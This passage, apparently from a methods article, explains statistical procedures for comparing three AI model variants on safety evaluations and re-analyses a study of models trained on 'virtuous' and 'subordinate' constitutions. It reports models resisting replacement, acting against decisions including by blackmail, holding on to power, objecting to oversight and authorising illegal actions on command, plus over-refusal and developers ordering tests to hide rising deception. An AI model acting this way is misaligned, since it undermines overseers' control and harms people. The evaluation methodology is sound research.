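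The plan can avoid this problem by reserving some alpha for any later measure that someone will need to make claims about, as the graph does for over-refusal. If the plan didn't reserve any, the evaluator can report the over-refusal estimate as exploratory and run a new evaluation on fresh items that tests over-refusal first.

Ordering tests is also difficult in safety evaluations because "no difference" is often the desired result. If variants 1 and 3 comply equally often, a gate that requires a significant difference in compliance will block the later tests 95% of the time. A better first test would be whether variant 3 is no worse than variant 1 within a fixed margin. Passing that test allows the later ones to proceed, although the one-sided tests that follow must have their own order at the 2.5% level.

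Putting the most serious measure first can also backfire if the behavior is rare. With 500 items per variant, an evaluator has about a 25% chance of detecting a rise in deception from 1% to 2%. The FDA describes cancer trials that make slower disease progression the primary outcome and survival a secondary one, partly because an effect on progression is easier to show. For model evaluations, reserving some alpha for the rare behavior and testing it with more items is probably better than moving it down the list.

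### Orders that favor the developer

A developer who suspects that deception has become worse can schedule its test after one for a measure on which the variants hardly differ. The plan still controls false positives, and the developer can publish it in advance, but any increase in deception will probably never count as confirmed. When the claims are that a variant is "no worse", a developer can start with easy measures and wide margins, so that the report shows several confirmed successes before it reaches the measure that matters.

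Choosing the order after seeing the results is worse, because it also breaks the error control, as choosing the primary pair afterwards does. The FDA warned in an earlier draft of its guidance that the choice of analyses after a failed trial "can be influenced by a desire for success", as quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Preregistration stops a developer from reordering the tests after seeing the results, but the developer can still choose a self-serving order in advance. As with the choice of primary pair, someone other than the developer should have a say in the ranking, which should reflect the severity of each harm and the power of each test. An outside evaluator who cares most about deception could ask for the deception test to start with its own share of alpha, so that no result on compliance can block it. The developer should publish the full list of tests and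 mark where testing stopped. It should also report signs of harm whether or not the procedure allowed a formal test of them. In the example, that includes the p-value of 0.041 for deception.

### Composite scores

A developer can avoid ordering the measures by combining them into one score, which needs only one three-group procedure. The FDA accepts this for outcomes of similar importance, such as heart attack, stroke and death. A combined score can also help when each event is too rare to test alone.

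A combined failure rate can improve while its most serious component gets worse. Suppose a developer tests two variants on 2,000 harmless requests each and counts a failure whenever the model refuses or deceives the user. From the first variant to the second, refusals fall from 10% to 6% and deception rises from 1% to 3%. The combined failure rate drops from 11% to 9%, with a p-value of about 0.035, so the developer can report a statistically significant improvement even though the rate of deception has tripled.

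The FDA asks researchers to examine and report every component. They don't need to correct for multiple testing if they use the components only to explain the composite result, but they do if they make separate claims about them. In the example, the claim would correctly fail if the developer required both a lower failure rate and a deception rate no worse than before.

### Screening many measures

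With fifty measures and three pairs there are 150 tests, too many to rank practically. A Bonferroni correction at an overall level of 0.05 sets the threshold for each test at 0.00033. If the purpose is to find behaviors worth a closer look, the evaluator may accept a few false leads and control the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected proportion of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, counted as zero when no hypotheses are rejected.

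The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and rejects the hypotheses with the *i* smallest p-values. If the procedure rejects 40 of 150 hypotheses, the fortieth p-value can be as high as about 0.0133. With an average of 5% false positives among the rejections, two of the 40 would be false.

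This is a poor standard for a headline result, which might be one of those two. The procedure also ignores priorities. Applied to the nine p-values in the worked example, it rejects H13 and H23 on over-refusal and H23 on compliance, but not the primary comparison on compliance. Researchers can also game it by adding measures on which the variants obviously differ, which raises the p-value threshold for the doubtful ones. It isn't an obvious choice even for the three comparisons on a single measure. One study called it the best of ten procedures for comparing three groups, but Frane disputes this because the study left out classical methods such as Tukey's.

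The ordinary proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and comparisons that share a variant may not meet that assumption. A version that works under any dependence divides the thresholds by about 5.6 for 150 tests, which removes much of the advantage. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) gives methods for designs in which rejecting one hypothesis leads to follow-up tests, with proofs for some kinds of dependence. Such a design suits three variants, because H123 can be tested first for each measure and the three pairs tested if it is rejected.

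Drug researchers have used false discovery rate methods on side-effect data, according to Dmitrienko and colleagues, while confirmatory trials must control the familywise error rate. The same division makes sense for models, with the looser false discovery rate standard used for screening. But screening can use the stricter one when effects are large and data are easy to collect. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model to adopt one style, such as friendliness, changes others, such as professionalism. They examined 156 pairs of styles in each of 16 combinations of model and type of conversation. On average, 59.1% of the pairs shifted by at least ten percentage points from an even split, and most of these shifts (55.8% of all pairs) remained significant under Holm's method, which controls the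 familywise error rate.

Of the 90 opening messages on each topic, Cho and colleagues used 10 to find side effects and kept the other 80 for experiments on reducing them. An evaluator could likewise screen fifty safety measures on a small part of the items, choose the few that need a firm answer, and test those in a planned order on the remaining items.

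## Choosing tests that fit evaluation data

Closed testing keeps the familywise error rate at 5% only if each of its tests has a false positive rate of at most 5%. That was easy to arrange in the invented example, where each variant answered its own random sample of prompts once. Real evaluations usually give every variant the same items, often run each item many times, and include groups of similar items. The outcome is often yes or no, and another language model may judge it. A test that ignores these features can have a false positive rate well above or below 5%, even when comparing a single pair of variants.

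### How many observations there are

Suppose an evaluator runs 10 prompts 240 times each on every variant. That gives 2,400 generations per variant, but if the claim is about harmful prompts in general, the evaluator has sampled only 10 of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a variant's average score, for *n* items with *K* generations each, as

(variance between items + variance within items / *K*) / *n*.

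Compliance results vary because the true compliance rate differs from item to item and because the generations for a single item differ. Extra generations per item reduce only the second source of variance.

In Miller's example, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally common among the items, so the variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them. For 10 prompts with 240 generations per prompt, the formula gives a variance of (1/12 + 1/1,440)/10, or 0.0084, and a standard error of 9.2 percentage points. An evaluator who treated all 2,400 generations as independent would calculate a variance of (1/4)/2,400 and a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, which is about nine times too small.

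| Prompts | Generations per prompt | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of prompts run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 9.2 | 30 |
| 100 | 24 | 3.0 | 277 |
| 600 | 4 | 1.4 | 1,200 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 1.0 | 2,400 |

When two variants answer the same prompts, whether generations can safely be pooled depends on how much the difference between the variants changes from prompt to prompt. If the difference were the same on every prompt, pooling would do no harm. But if the two variants' compliance rates have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, an ordinary test on the pooled generations from 10 prompts would find a significant difference between two equally compliant variants about 76% of the time. Using a stricter multiple-comparison procedure for the three pairs wouldn't correct an error that large.

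The simplest remedy is to average each variant's scores on each item and analyse those averages. Repeated generations are still useful because averaging them reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant with one answer per question, but only by 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages many answers. Lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the responses are) is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under test and, as Miller shows, can increase the variance between items.

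Similar items cause the same problem as repeated generations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their generations as one unit, which reduces one measurement from 195 observations to 75. In Miller's results for Anthropic models, allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by about 3 on a reading test with many questions per passage, and by 1.9 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. A cautious analysis of Anthropic's Siren test would treat its 26 sandbox environments as the units instead of its 1,700 items.

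The design effect is a quick way to gauge the loss. It equals 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of responses per cluster and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, using 350 prompts. With a ρ of 0.171 and about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses held about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Keough's main test of the three generations treated every response as independent and gave a statistic of 294. Dividing that by 5.15, a crude correction, gives 57, which is still far above the 6 needed for significance, but a modest difference might not have remained significant after the same correction.

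Standard formulas for clustered data need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that a nominal 5% test can have a false positive rate of 8% to 12% with only 11 to 20. With ten prompts, a paired t-test on the ten per-prompt averages or a permutation test is safer.

The right unit also depends on the claim. Wang notes that if only one specific set of questions matters, the randomness in the answers is the only noise to measure. An evaluator who wants to know how three variants respond to ten jailbreak prompts circulating online can therefore use all 240 generations from each variant, provided the report limits the claim to those ten prompts. A broader claim can require more than extra prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) states that the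 model is the experimental unit in a comparison of several models. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about constitutions in general, not just the models they trained on them, would need to train several models on each one.

### Tests for three variants on the same items

Suppose the three variants in the invented example had all answered the same 500 prompts, with compliance rates still at 8%, 12% and 9%.

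| Variants that complied | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 424 |
| All three | 25 |
| Only 1 | 8 |
| Only 2 | 18 |
| Only 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 |

McNemar's test compares two variants using only the prompts on which they disagree. Variant 2 complied where variant 1 refused on 30 prompts, and the reverse happened on 10. If the two were equally compliant, the 40 disagreements would split about evenly. The test statistic is (30 − 10)²/40, or 10, with a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value is 0.007 for variants 2 and 3, and 0.37 for variants 1 and 3.

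Cochran's Q extends this test to the global hypothesis. With three variants, it simplifies to

Q = [(C1 − C2)² + (C1 − C3)² + (C2 − C3)²] / D,

where C1, C2 and C3 are the numbers of prompts each variant complied with, and D is the number of prompts on which the three didn't all do the same. In the example, Q is (400 + 25 + 225)/51, or 12.7. The threshold at the 5% level is 5.99, and the p-value is 0.0017.

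Classic closed testing therefore rejects H12 and H23, with adjusted p-values of 0.0017 and 0.007. With separate samples and the same rates, it rejected no hypotheses. The gain comes from the 25 prompts that every variant complied with and the 424 that every variant refused, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise. The gain is smaller when the variants agree less often. In the MMLU-Pro results that Mandujano Reyes analysed, accounting for the shared questions lowered the global p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005, but the number of significant pairs stayed at five.

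| Score for each item | Test of H123 | Test of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, one generation | Cochran's Q | McNemar's test |
| Average of several generations, or a graded score | Repeated-measures analysis of variance | Paired t-test |
| Either kind, including clustered items | Permutation of all three labels | Permutation of two labels |

Repeated-measures analysis of variance separates differences between items from differences between variants. Some researchers use the rank-based Friedman test instead. For yes-or-no scores, the Friedman test with a correction for ties is the same as Cochran's Q.

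Cochran's Q and repeated-measures analysis of variance assume that the difference in scores between two variants varies across items by about the same amount for every pair. This assumption may fail when a developer compares a model, a minor update and a differently trained model, because the first two will give nearly identical responses. If those two always agree, Q is twice the McNemar statistic for either of them against the third variant, and its false positive rate rises to about 8%. Most software offers the Greenhouse–Geisser correction for analysis of variance. The single-pair gate and Shaffer's method avoid the problem because they use only the pairwise tests.

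For clustered items, Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed model, a regression that treats clusters and questions as random samples. It must include both levels. The standard error of a difference between two language models was 0.0157 with subject categories alone and 0.0130 once questions were added. Even with both levels, the mixed model assumes that one language model's advantage over another is the same in every cluster. If a variant is worse on every prompt built from the same scenario, the mixed model will underestimate the uncertainty. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences allows for advantages that vary by cluster, as does shuffling labels by cluster.

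### Shuffling the variant labels

If the three variants behave identically, it makes no difference which score on an item carries which variant's label. A permutation test uses this fact to work out how large the differences would be by chance:

1. Average the generations to get one score per variant on each item.
2. Calculate a statistic for H123, such as the sum of the squared differences between the three variants' averages. For a version of closed Tukey, use the largest difference instead.
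3. Shuffle the three labels at random within each item, independently of the other items. If items come in clusters, use the same shuffle for every item in a cluster.
4. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the shuffle about 10,000 times.
5. Add one to the number of shuffles whose statistic was at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the global p-value.
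6. If it is at most 0.05, test each pair in the same way, using only that pair's scores and shuffling only its two labels.

The last step matters because H12 can be true even when variant 3 behaves differently. Shuffling all three labels would mix variant 3's scores into the comparison and could invalidate the test of H12.

The method needs no formula for the distribution of scores, but it can't produce small p-values from very few clusters. With five clusters, a pair's labels can be arranged in only 32 ways, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. A significant result at the 5% level requires at least six clusters, and ten allow p-values down to 0.002. The *evalci* library includes the two-label version and checks every arrangement when there are 12 or fewer items. The three-label version takes only a few more lines of code.

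The test checks whether the variants behave identically on every item, which is a stronger hypothesis than equal averages. With many items, the pairwise version is still a good test of equal averages, but the global version has the same weakness as Cochran's Q when two variants are nearly identical.

### Corrections after the global test

In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected pairwise tests had a familywise error rate of 0.192, compared with 0.052 for repeated-measures analysis of variance and 0.042 for Bonferroni's method. In the MMLU-Pro data, the same 3 of the 5 significant pairs remained significant under Bonferroni and Holm, but in the mixed model one of those 3 had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

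Mandujano Reyes advises following a significant global test with adjusted pairwise tests. This advice is sound for four or more models but stricter than necessary for three, because at most one pairwise hypothesis can still be true once the global hypothesis, H123, is false.

Small evaluations need more care because many standard methods rely on large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents the evalstats software package and simulations of the methods behind it. For a single pair with yes-or-no scores and 20 to 100 items, the exact version of McNemar's test gave false positives only 1.0% of the time, which reduces its power. The less strict mid-p version raised this rate to 1.9% and increased power from 28% to 33%. For numerical scores, Arawjo prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, although the paired t-test did about equally well. Bootstrap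 confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow. On paired yes-or-no scores with 100 items, the standard version covered the true difference only 89% of the time, instead of 95%. The *evalci* library reports bootstrap intervals with its paired tests, so its users have reason to be wary of them in small evaluations.

Arawjo also compared eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, including no correction. The table gives the familywise error rates for three groups, averaged over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000 items.

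| Method | Yes or no | Continuous | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm or Shaffer | 2.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The Romano–Wolf and Westfall–Young methods resample or shuffle the data to estimate how closely the pairwise tests are related, which brings their error rates closer to the permitted 5%. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer, because Romano–Wolf can fail in small samples. On real benchmark data with ten items, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8%.

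Arawjo also chooses Shaffer's method whenever any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. This is true of many safety evaluations, since a variant that complies with 3% of 100 harmful prompts produces only three such cases. Choosing Shaffer's method has little downside, because its average power to single out the best group was practically the same as Romano–Wolf's for every type of score. Arawjo didn't test the closed versions of analysis of variance, Tukey or Dunnett, so the simulations don't show how those perform in small samples.

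### When a language model scores the responses

Evaluators often have another language model, called a judge, decide whether a response is harmful. The judge's errors largely cancel out in a comparison if they affect all variants equally, but errors that affect one variant more than another look like a real difference.

Suppose two variants each comply with 10% of harmful prompts. The judge recognises every harmful response, but it also marks some refusals as harmful: 2% of variant 1's and 5% of variant 2's, which are longer and discuss the topic more. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 14.5%. With a separate sample of 500 prompts for each variant, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference about 24% of the time. With 5,000 prompts each, it would find one about 98% of the time. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix this, because the measured rates really do differ.

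Checking that the judge usually agrees with people doesn't solve the problem either. In this example, Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.85, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, the false positive rate was about 37% even with a κ of 0.81. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. The simulated judges were deliberately biased, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in practice.

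Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 student essays on four topics. Six judges from different providers scored the essays, and their average had a κ of 0.66 with human ratings. The global test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. Trained raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

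The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a random sample of human labels to correct the judge's scores:

1. People score a random sample of items, using the same items for every variant.
2. For each variant, the evaluator compares the judge's scores with the human ones to estimate the judge's average error.
3. The evaluator subtracts that error from the judge's average over all items, and widens the confidence interval because the error is itself an estimate.

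Later refinements give the judge less weight when it is unreliable. In the essay example, the corrected global p-value was 0.31 with 30 human labels per topic. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per variant and warns against also using the labeled items to improve the judge's instructions.

The correction also shows how little a judge may add. For an average score, the effective number of human labels is approximately

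L / [1 − r²(1 − L/N)],

where people label L of the N items and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs. In the example with two equally compliant variants, r² is about 0.73. With human labels for 100 of 500 prompts, the evaluation would be worth about 240 human-scored prompts per variant, and the evaluator should use that figure when planning for power. If the expected difference is small, it may be better to have people score every response. The evalstats correction also requires at least 50 items and doesn't yet work with repeated generations.

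In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 responses from four models on the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in overall strictness among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average safety score, and adding more items would not reduce that part. Much of it should cancel in comparisons between variants if the same judges score every variant. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and these disagreements can differ between variants. Averaging over more judges reduces both parts but doesn't remove a bias the judges share, as the six judges in the essay example showed.

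## A worked analysis of three constitution-trained models

Del Pinal and colleagues trained language models on opposed constitutions and compared them three at a time on several safety measures. They reported the pairwise p-values and stated that those for the two larger base models were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so readers can apply the three-group procedures themselves. Most of the main findings are strong enough to stay significant under any correction, but a few have p-values so close to 0.05 that their significance depends on the procedure or the choice of primary comparison.

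### The models and the tests

The study started from three existing models, Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and the much larger Mistral-Large. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a helpful-only control, a "virtuous" version and a "subordinate" version of both Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large. The virtuous and subordinate constitutions have ten articles each. The virtuous one draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, and the subordinate one on the passages about the "natural slave" in the *Politics*.

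Part of the training data was ordinary helpful answers written without a constitution. The rest was answers that had been criticized and rewritten three times under the constitution. The two constitutions can lead to the same answer. In an example from Mistral-7B's training data, both lead to a refusal to explain how to steal a wallet. But when asked whether it is happy for humans to monitor everything it does, the model declines in the virtuous answer and welcomes the monitoring in the subordinate one.

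There were five main measures:

- **Endorsement.** The share of 779 statements, on matters such as wanting power or accepting oversight, to which the model gave the answer that would be worrying in a very powerful AI.
- **Resistance under pressure.** In 50 workplace scenarios, a second model pressed the tested model to give up some power, tool or independence over up to ten turns. A judge model scored the resistance from 1 to 10.
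- **Acting against decisions.** The tested model read an inbox announcing, for example, its own replacement. The measure is how often it acted against the decision, and it counts a polite request to reconsider as well as blackmail.
- **HarmBench.** The share of 300 harmful requests with which the model complied.
- **Harmful sign-offs.** In ten company scenarios, managers overrode an expert's warning and told the model to authorise something illegal or unsafe. The measure is how often it did.

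The table gives the overall results for the Qwen3.5 versions with the most training. Resistance is an average score, and the other figures are percentages.

| Base model and measure | Helpful-only | Virtuous | Subordinate | p-value, virtuous and subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: endorsement | 49.8 | 49.7 | 29.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Qwen3.5: resistance | 4.83 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
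| Qwen3.5: acting against decisions | 54.3 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| Qwen3.5: HarmBench | 11.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3.5: harmful sign-offs | 17.5 | 8.5 | 63.0 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Large: endorsement | 60.3 | 51.1 | 35.6 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mistral-Large: acting against decisions | 51.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Mistral-Large: HarmBench | 35.0 | 14.0 | 20.7 | 0.031 |
| Mistral-Large: harmful sign-offs | 78.2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 0.003 |

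The subordinate models held on to power and independence less, but did more harm when told to. The study's tables of pairwise comparisons contain 456 p-values across all three base models. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the threshold at about 0.00011, and six of the nine results above would still pass, all except the two HarmBench results and the sign-offs on Mistral-Large. The case that subordinate models are less safe in ordinary use doesn't depend on those three, because the sign-off result on Qwen3.5 is very strong and HarmBench on Mistral-7B gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸.

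The sign-off results also show the effect of choosing the right unit of analysis. On Mistral-Large, each model produced 2,400 generations from only ten prompts. Del Pinal and colleagues compared the ten per-prompt rates, which puts the virtuous and subordinate models about four standard errors apart. Treating the generations as independent would have increased the gap to about 15 standard errors.

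All the p-values in the table compare the virtuous model with the subordinate one. Showing that virtuous training makes a model more dangerous than it would otherwise be requires a comparison with the helpful-only control, and the results for the two larger models give that claim little support. Their virtuous versions scored about the same as the control or lower on endorsement and on acting against decisions, and higher only on resistance under pressure. The Mistral-7B result favors the claim, since 1,000 further training examples, half of them revised under the virtuous constitution, raised a generically trained model's endorsement rate from 32% to 53%. Del Pinal and colleagues mainly argue that there is a trade-off between the two kinds of constitution, so virtuous against subordinate is the natural primary comparison for their question.

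The re-analyses below were done after the results were known, and the results guided the choice of rows. The re-analyses can therefore illustrate the procedures, but they don't confirm anything about the models.

### HarmBench on Mistral-Large

The helpful-only model complied with 105 of the 300 requests, the virtuous model with 42 and the subordinate model with 62. A chi-squared test of all three models gives a statistic of about 38.8 and a global p-value of about four in a billion.

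| Pair | Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Classic closed testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and helpful-only | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | **6.6 × 10⁻⁹** | **6.6 × 10⁻⁹** | **3.9 × 10⁻⁹** |
| Subordinate and helpful-only | 0.00009 | **0.00027** | **0.00018** | **0.00009** |
| Virtuous and subordinate | 0.031 | 0.093 | **0.031** | **0.031** |

Under Bonferroni's method, the evaluator can't claim that the virtuous and subordinate models differ. Tukey's method used alone gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.08, so it doesn't support the claim either. Holm's method and closed testing do support it, because the helpful-only model clearly differs from the other two, which leaves only one equality in doubt. All eight closed procedures for three groups give an adjusted p-value of 0.031 for this pair, so the choice of primary comparison makes no difference here.

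The helpful-only control complied so much more often than the other two models that the global test is easily significant, so the comparison between the two constitutions can still be tested at the full 5% level after the correction. That is legitimate, but the comparison's p-value of 0.031 is no stronger evidence than the same p-value from a study of two models. A control doesn't always help this much. On Qwen3.5, the helpful-only model's compliance rate of 11.1% lay between those of the virtuous and subordinate models.

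The published tests treat the models' responses as separate samples, although every model answered the same 300 requests. McNemar's test would account for this by using the number of requests on which the virtuous and subordinate models disagreed. The study doesn't report that number, but the models' compliance totals limit it. If the subordinate model complied with every request that the virtuous model complied with, they disagreed on 20 requests, and the p-value is about 0.000008. If they never complied with the same request, they disagreed on 104, and the p-value is 0.0499.

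The paired result is therefore significant at the 5% level whatever the overlap, though only barely in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because both models complied with nearly half the requests for misinformation and few of those about chemical and biological weapons. If their responses were independent within each subject category, they would disagree on about 71 requests, which would give a p-value of about 0.018.

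The gap between the subordinate and virtuous models also varies by category and base model. The subordinate model complied with 20 more requests overall, and 15 of those came from cybercrime, where it complied with 24 and the virtuous model with 9. On misinformation, both complied with 29. On Mistral-7B, however, misinformation showed the widest gap, 43% against 6%, and on Qwen3.5 the subordinate model did slightly better than the virtuous one on cybercrime. The overall direction is the same on all three base models, which is better evidence than a single p-value of 0.031, but the study doesn't establish which kinds of misuse a subordinate constitution makes easier.

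### HarmBench on Qwen3.5

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the wording of the virtuous constitution. They trained another version of Qwen3.5 with a "minimal" constitution, a single sentence such as "Be virtuous", and compared it with the full virtuous and subordinate versions. This gives three constitution-trained models, none of which is a control.

Excluding requests that the judge declined to score, the full virtuous model complied with 9.3% of requests, the minimal one with 9.4% and the subordinate one with 15.4%. Counts of 26 out of 280, 26 out of 277 and 43 out of 280 reproduce the published percentages and p-values. These counts give a global p-value of 0.035.

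| Procedure | Full virtuous and subordinate | Minimal virtuous and subordinate | Full and minimal virtuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.967 |
| Bonferroni | 0.087 | 0.096 | 1.000 |
| Holm | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.967 |
| Closed Tukey | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.967 |
| Closed Dunnett, subordinate as reference | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.967 |
| Classic closed testing | **0.035** | **0.035** | 0.967 |
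| Gate on full virtuous and subordinate | **0.029** | **0.032** | 0.967 |
| Gate on full and minimal virtuous | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

Holm's method no longer helps, because no pair has a p-value below its first threshold. Classic closed testing does better because it sums all the squared differences, two of which are nearly equal here. Closed Tukey uses only the largest difference, so the second virtuous model adds no evidence against the global hypothesis.

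An evaluator who chose among these procedures after seeing the results could report two significant differences or none, which is why Goeman and Solari want the choice made independently of the data. A reasonable plan for this study would have made the comparison between the full virtuous and subordinate models primary and used the minimal version to check the wording. Because that plan gives the lowest p-values in the table, readers would have good reason to distrust anyone who proposed it now that the results are known.

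The minimal version also illustrates why a non-significant difference can be weak evidence of equivalence. Its compliance rate is almost identical to the full version's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 5 percentage points. The evaluator could call the minimal constitution no worse only by allowing a margin of about five points, which is more than half the compliance rate.

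### Ten scenarios about acquiring power

The test of resistance under pressure has ten scenarios in each of five categories. In the "acquiring power" category, the virtuous version of Qwen3.5 scored an average of 5.50, the helpful-only version 4.75 and the subordinate version 3.50. Del Pinal and colleagues ran each scenario twice on each model, averaged the two scores and compared the models with paired t-tests on the ten scenarios.

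The paper doesn't give a global p-value, but we can calculate one from the means and the three pairwise p-values, because together they determine how much the differences between models vary across scenarios. A repeated-measures analysis of variance gives a global p-value of about 0.003.

| Procedure | Virtuous and subordinate | Virtuous and helpful-only | Subordinate and helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
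| Unadjusted | 0.002 | 0.209 | 0.025 |
| Bonferroni | **0.006** | 0.627 | 0.075 |
| Holm | **0.006** | 0.209 | 0.050 |
| Classic closed testing | **0.003** | 0.209 | **0.025** |
| Gate on virtuous and subordinate | **0.002** | 0.209 | **0.025** |
| Gate on subordinate and helpful-only | **0.025** | 0.209 | **0.025** |
| Gate on virtuous and helpful-only | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.209 |

Holm's method puts the comparison between the subordinate and helpful-only models right at the 5% threshold. The published p-value of 0.025 is rounded, so the adjusted value could be anywhere from 0.049 to 0.051. Shaffer's improvement resolves this by testing the second p-value at the full 5%, so the evaluator can reject both hypotheses.

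Each of the three gates suits a different question. An evaluator mainly interested in how the two constitutions differ would put the gate on the comparison between the virtuous and subordinate models, and could report that the subordinate model gave up power more readily than either of the others. An evaluator who wants to know whether the virtuous constitution makes a model hold on to power more than plain helpfulness training does would put the gate on the comparison between the virtuous and helpful-only models. That gate stays closed, so the evaluator can report nothing, even though the virtuous and subordinate models differ by two points on a ten-point scale.

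This seems harsh, but the second evaluator did answer the question that mattered. The ten scenarios don't show a difference between the virtuous model and the control. The two-point gap is still worth publishing as an exploratory result. If the evaluator had expected to want it as a headline result, classic closed testing would have been the safer plan, with almost no downside here.

Placing the gate on the comparison of subordinate with helpful-only has a milder drawback. The gate opens, but it raises the adjusted p-value for virtuous and subordinate from 0.002 to 0.025, because no comparison behind the gate can have a lower adjusted p-value than the one that opened it. Goeman and Solari show the same effect in an invented drug trial with a placebo, a low dose and a high dose. The high dose differs from the placebo with a p-value below 0.001, but a gate on the low dose raises this to 0.027.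 All three differences remain significant, so the gate only makes the evidence appear weaker.

### The five categories together

Acquiring power is one of five categories in the table. Each category compares three pairs of models, which makes fifteen tests, and three more tests compare the pairs across all categories combined. Six of the fifteen p-values are below 0.05, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. A Bonferroni correction for fifteen tests leaves two significant. An evaluator could keep more significant results by making the virtuous and subordinate models the primary pair in every category and planning the order of the tests.

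One defensible order starts with independence from oversight, since every other fault is harder to correct in a model that resists oversight. Next come self-preservation, acquiring power, keeping capabilities and standing its ground. The table compares a serial gate in this order with an equal split, which tests each category at 1%. The last column shows a plan that first tests all 50 scenarios together at 5% and, if that test is significant, applies Holm's method to the five categories.

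| Category | p-value, virtuous and subordinate | Serial gate | Equal split | Combined score, then Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from oversight | 0.283 | No | No | No |
| Self-preservation | 0.002 | No | **Rejected** | **Rejected** |
| Acquiring power | 0.002 | No | **Rejected** | **Rejected** |
| Keeping capabilities | 0.085 | No | No | No |
| Standing its ground | 0.004 | No | **Rejected** | **Rejected** |

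The serial gate stops at the first test and confirms nothing. The other two plans each confirm three differences. Under the equal split, the evaluator could also test the remaining pairs in those three categories at 1%, but none passes. The closest is the comparison between the virtuous and helpful-only models on standing its ground, with a p-value of 0.011.

Starting with the combined score suits these data best. Del Pinal and colleagues advise treating the result for all 50 scenarios as the summary and the category results as indicative, because each category has only ten scenarios. The combined test, with a p-value of 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, would have been significant under any plan, and testing it first leaves the full 5% significance level for the categories. As with any composite score, the category results still need to be reported.

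The comparison on independence from oversight probably failed because there were so few scenarios. The virtuous model scored 0.95 points higher than the subordinate one, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 2.8, which includes a difference as large as the two points on acquiring power. The test of acting against decisions had 48 prompts per category, with ten generations each. In that test, the virtuous model objected to new oversight in 36.0% of generations and the subordinate model in 13.8% (p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁹). Every category in the test has a p-value below one in a million for this pair, so a serial gate would have confirmed all five differences in any order.

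## Recording the plan and reporting against it

When the choice of procedure can decide the result, as it can for Qwen3.5 on HarmBench, readers need evidence that the evaluator made that choice before seeing the data. The usual evidence is a preregistration, a dated plan that the evaluator deposits with someone else before collecting data.

### What the plan should fix

The table lists what a plan needs, with example entries from an invented evaluation of the same three variants: the previous release (1), the new model (2) and the new model with safeguards (3).

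| What to fix | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release variant 3 |
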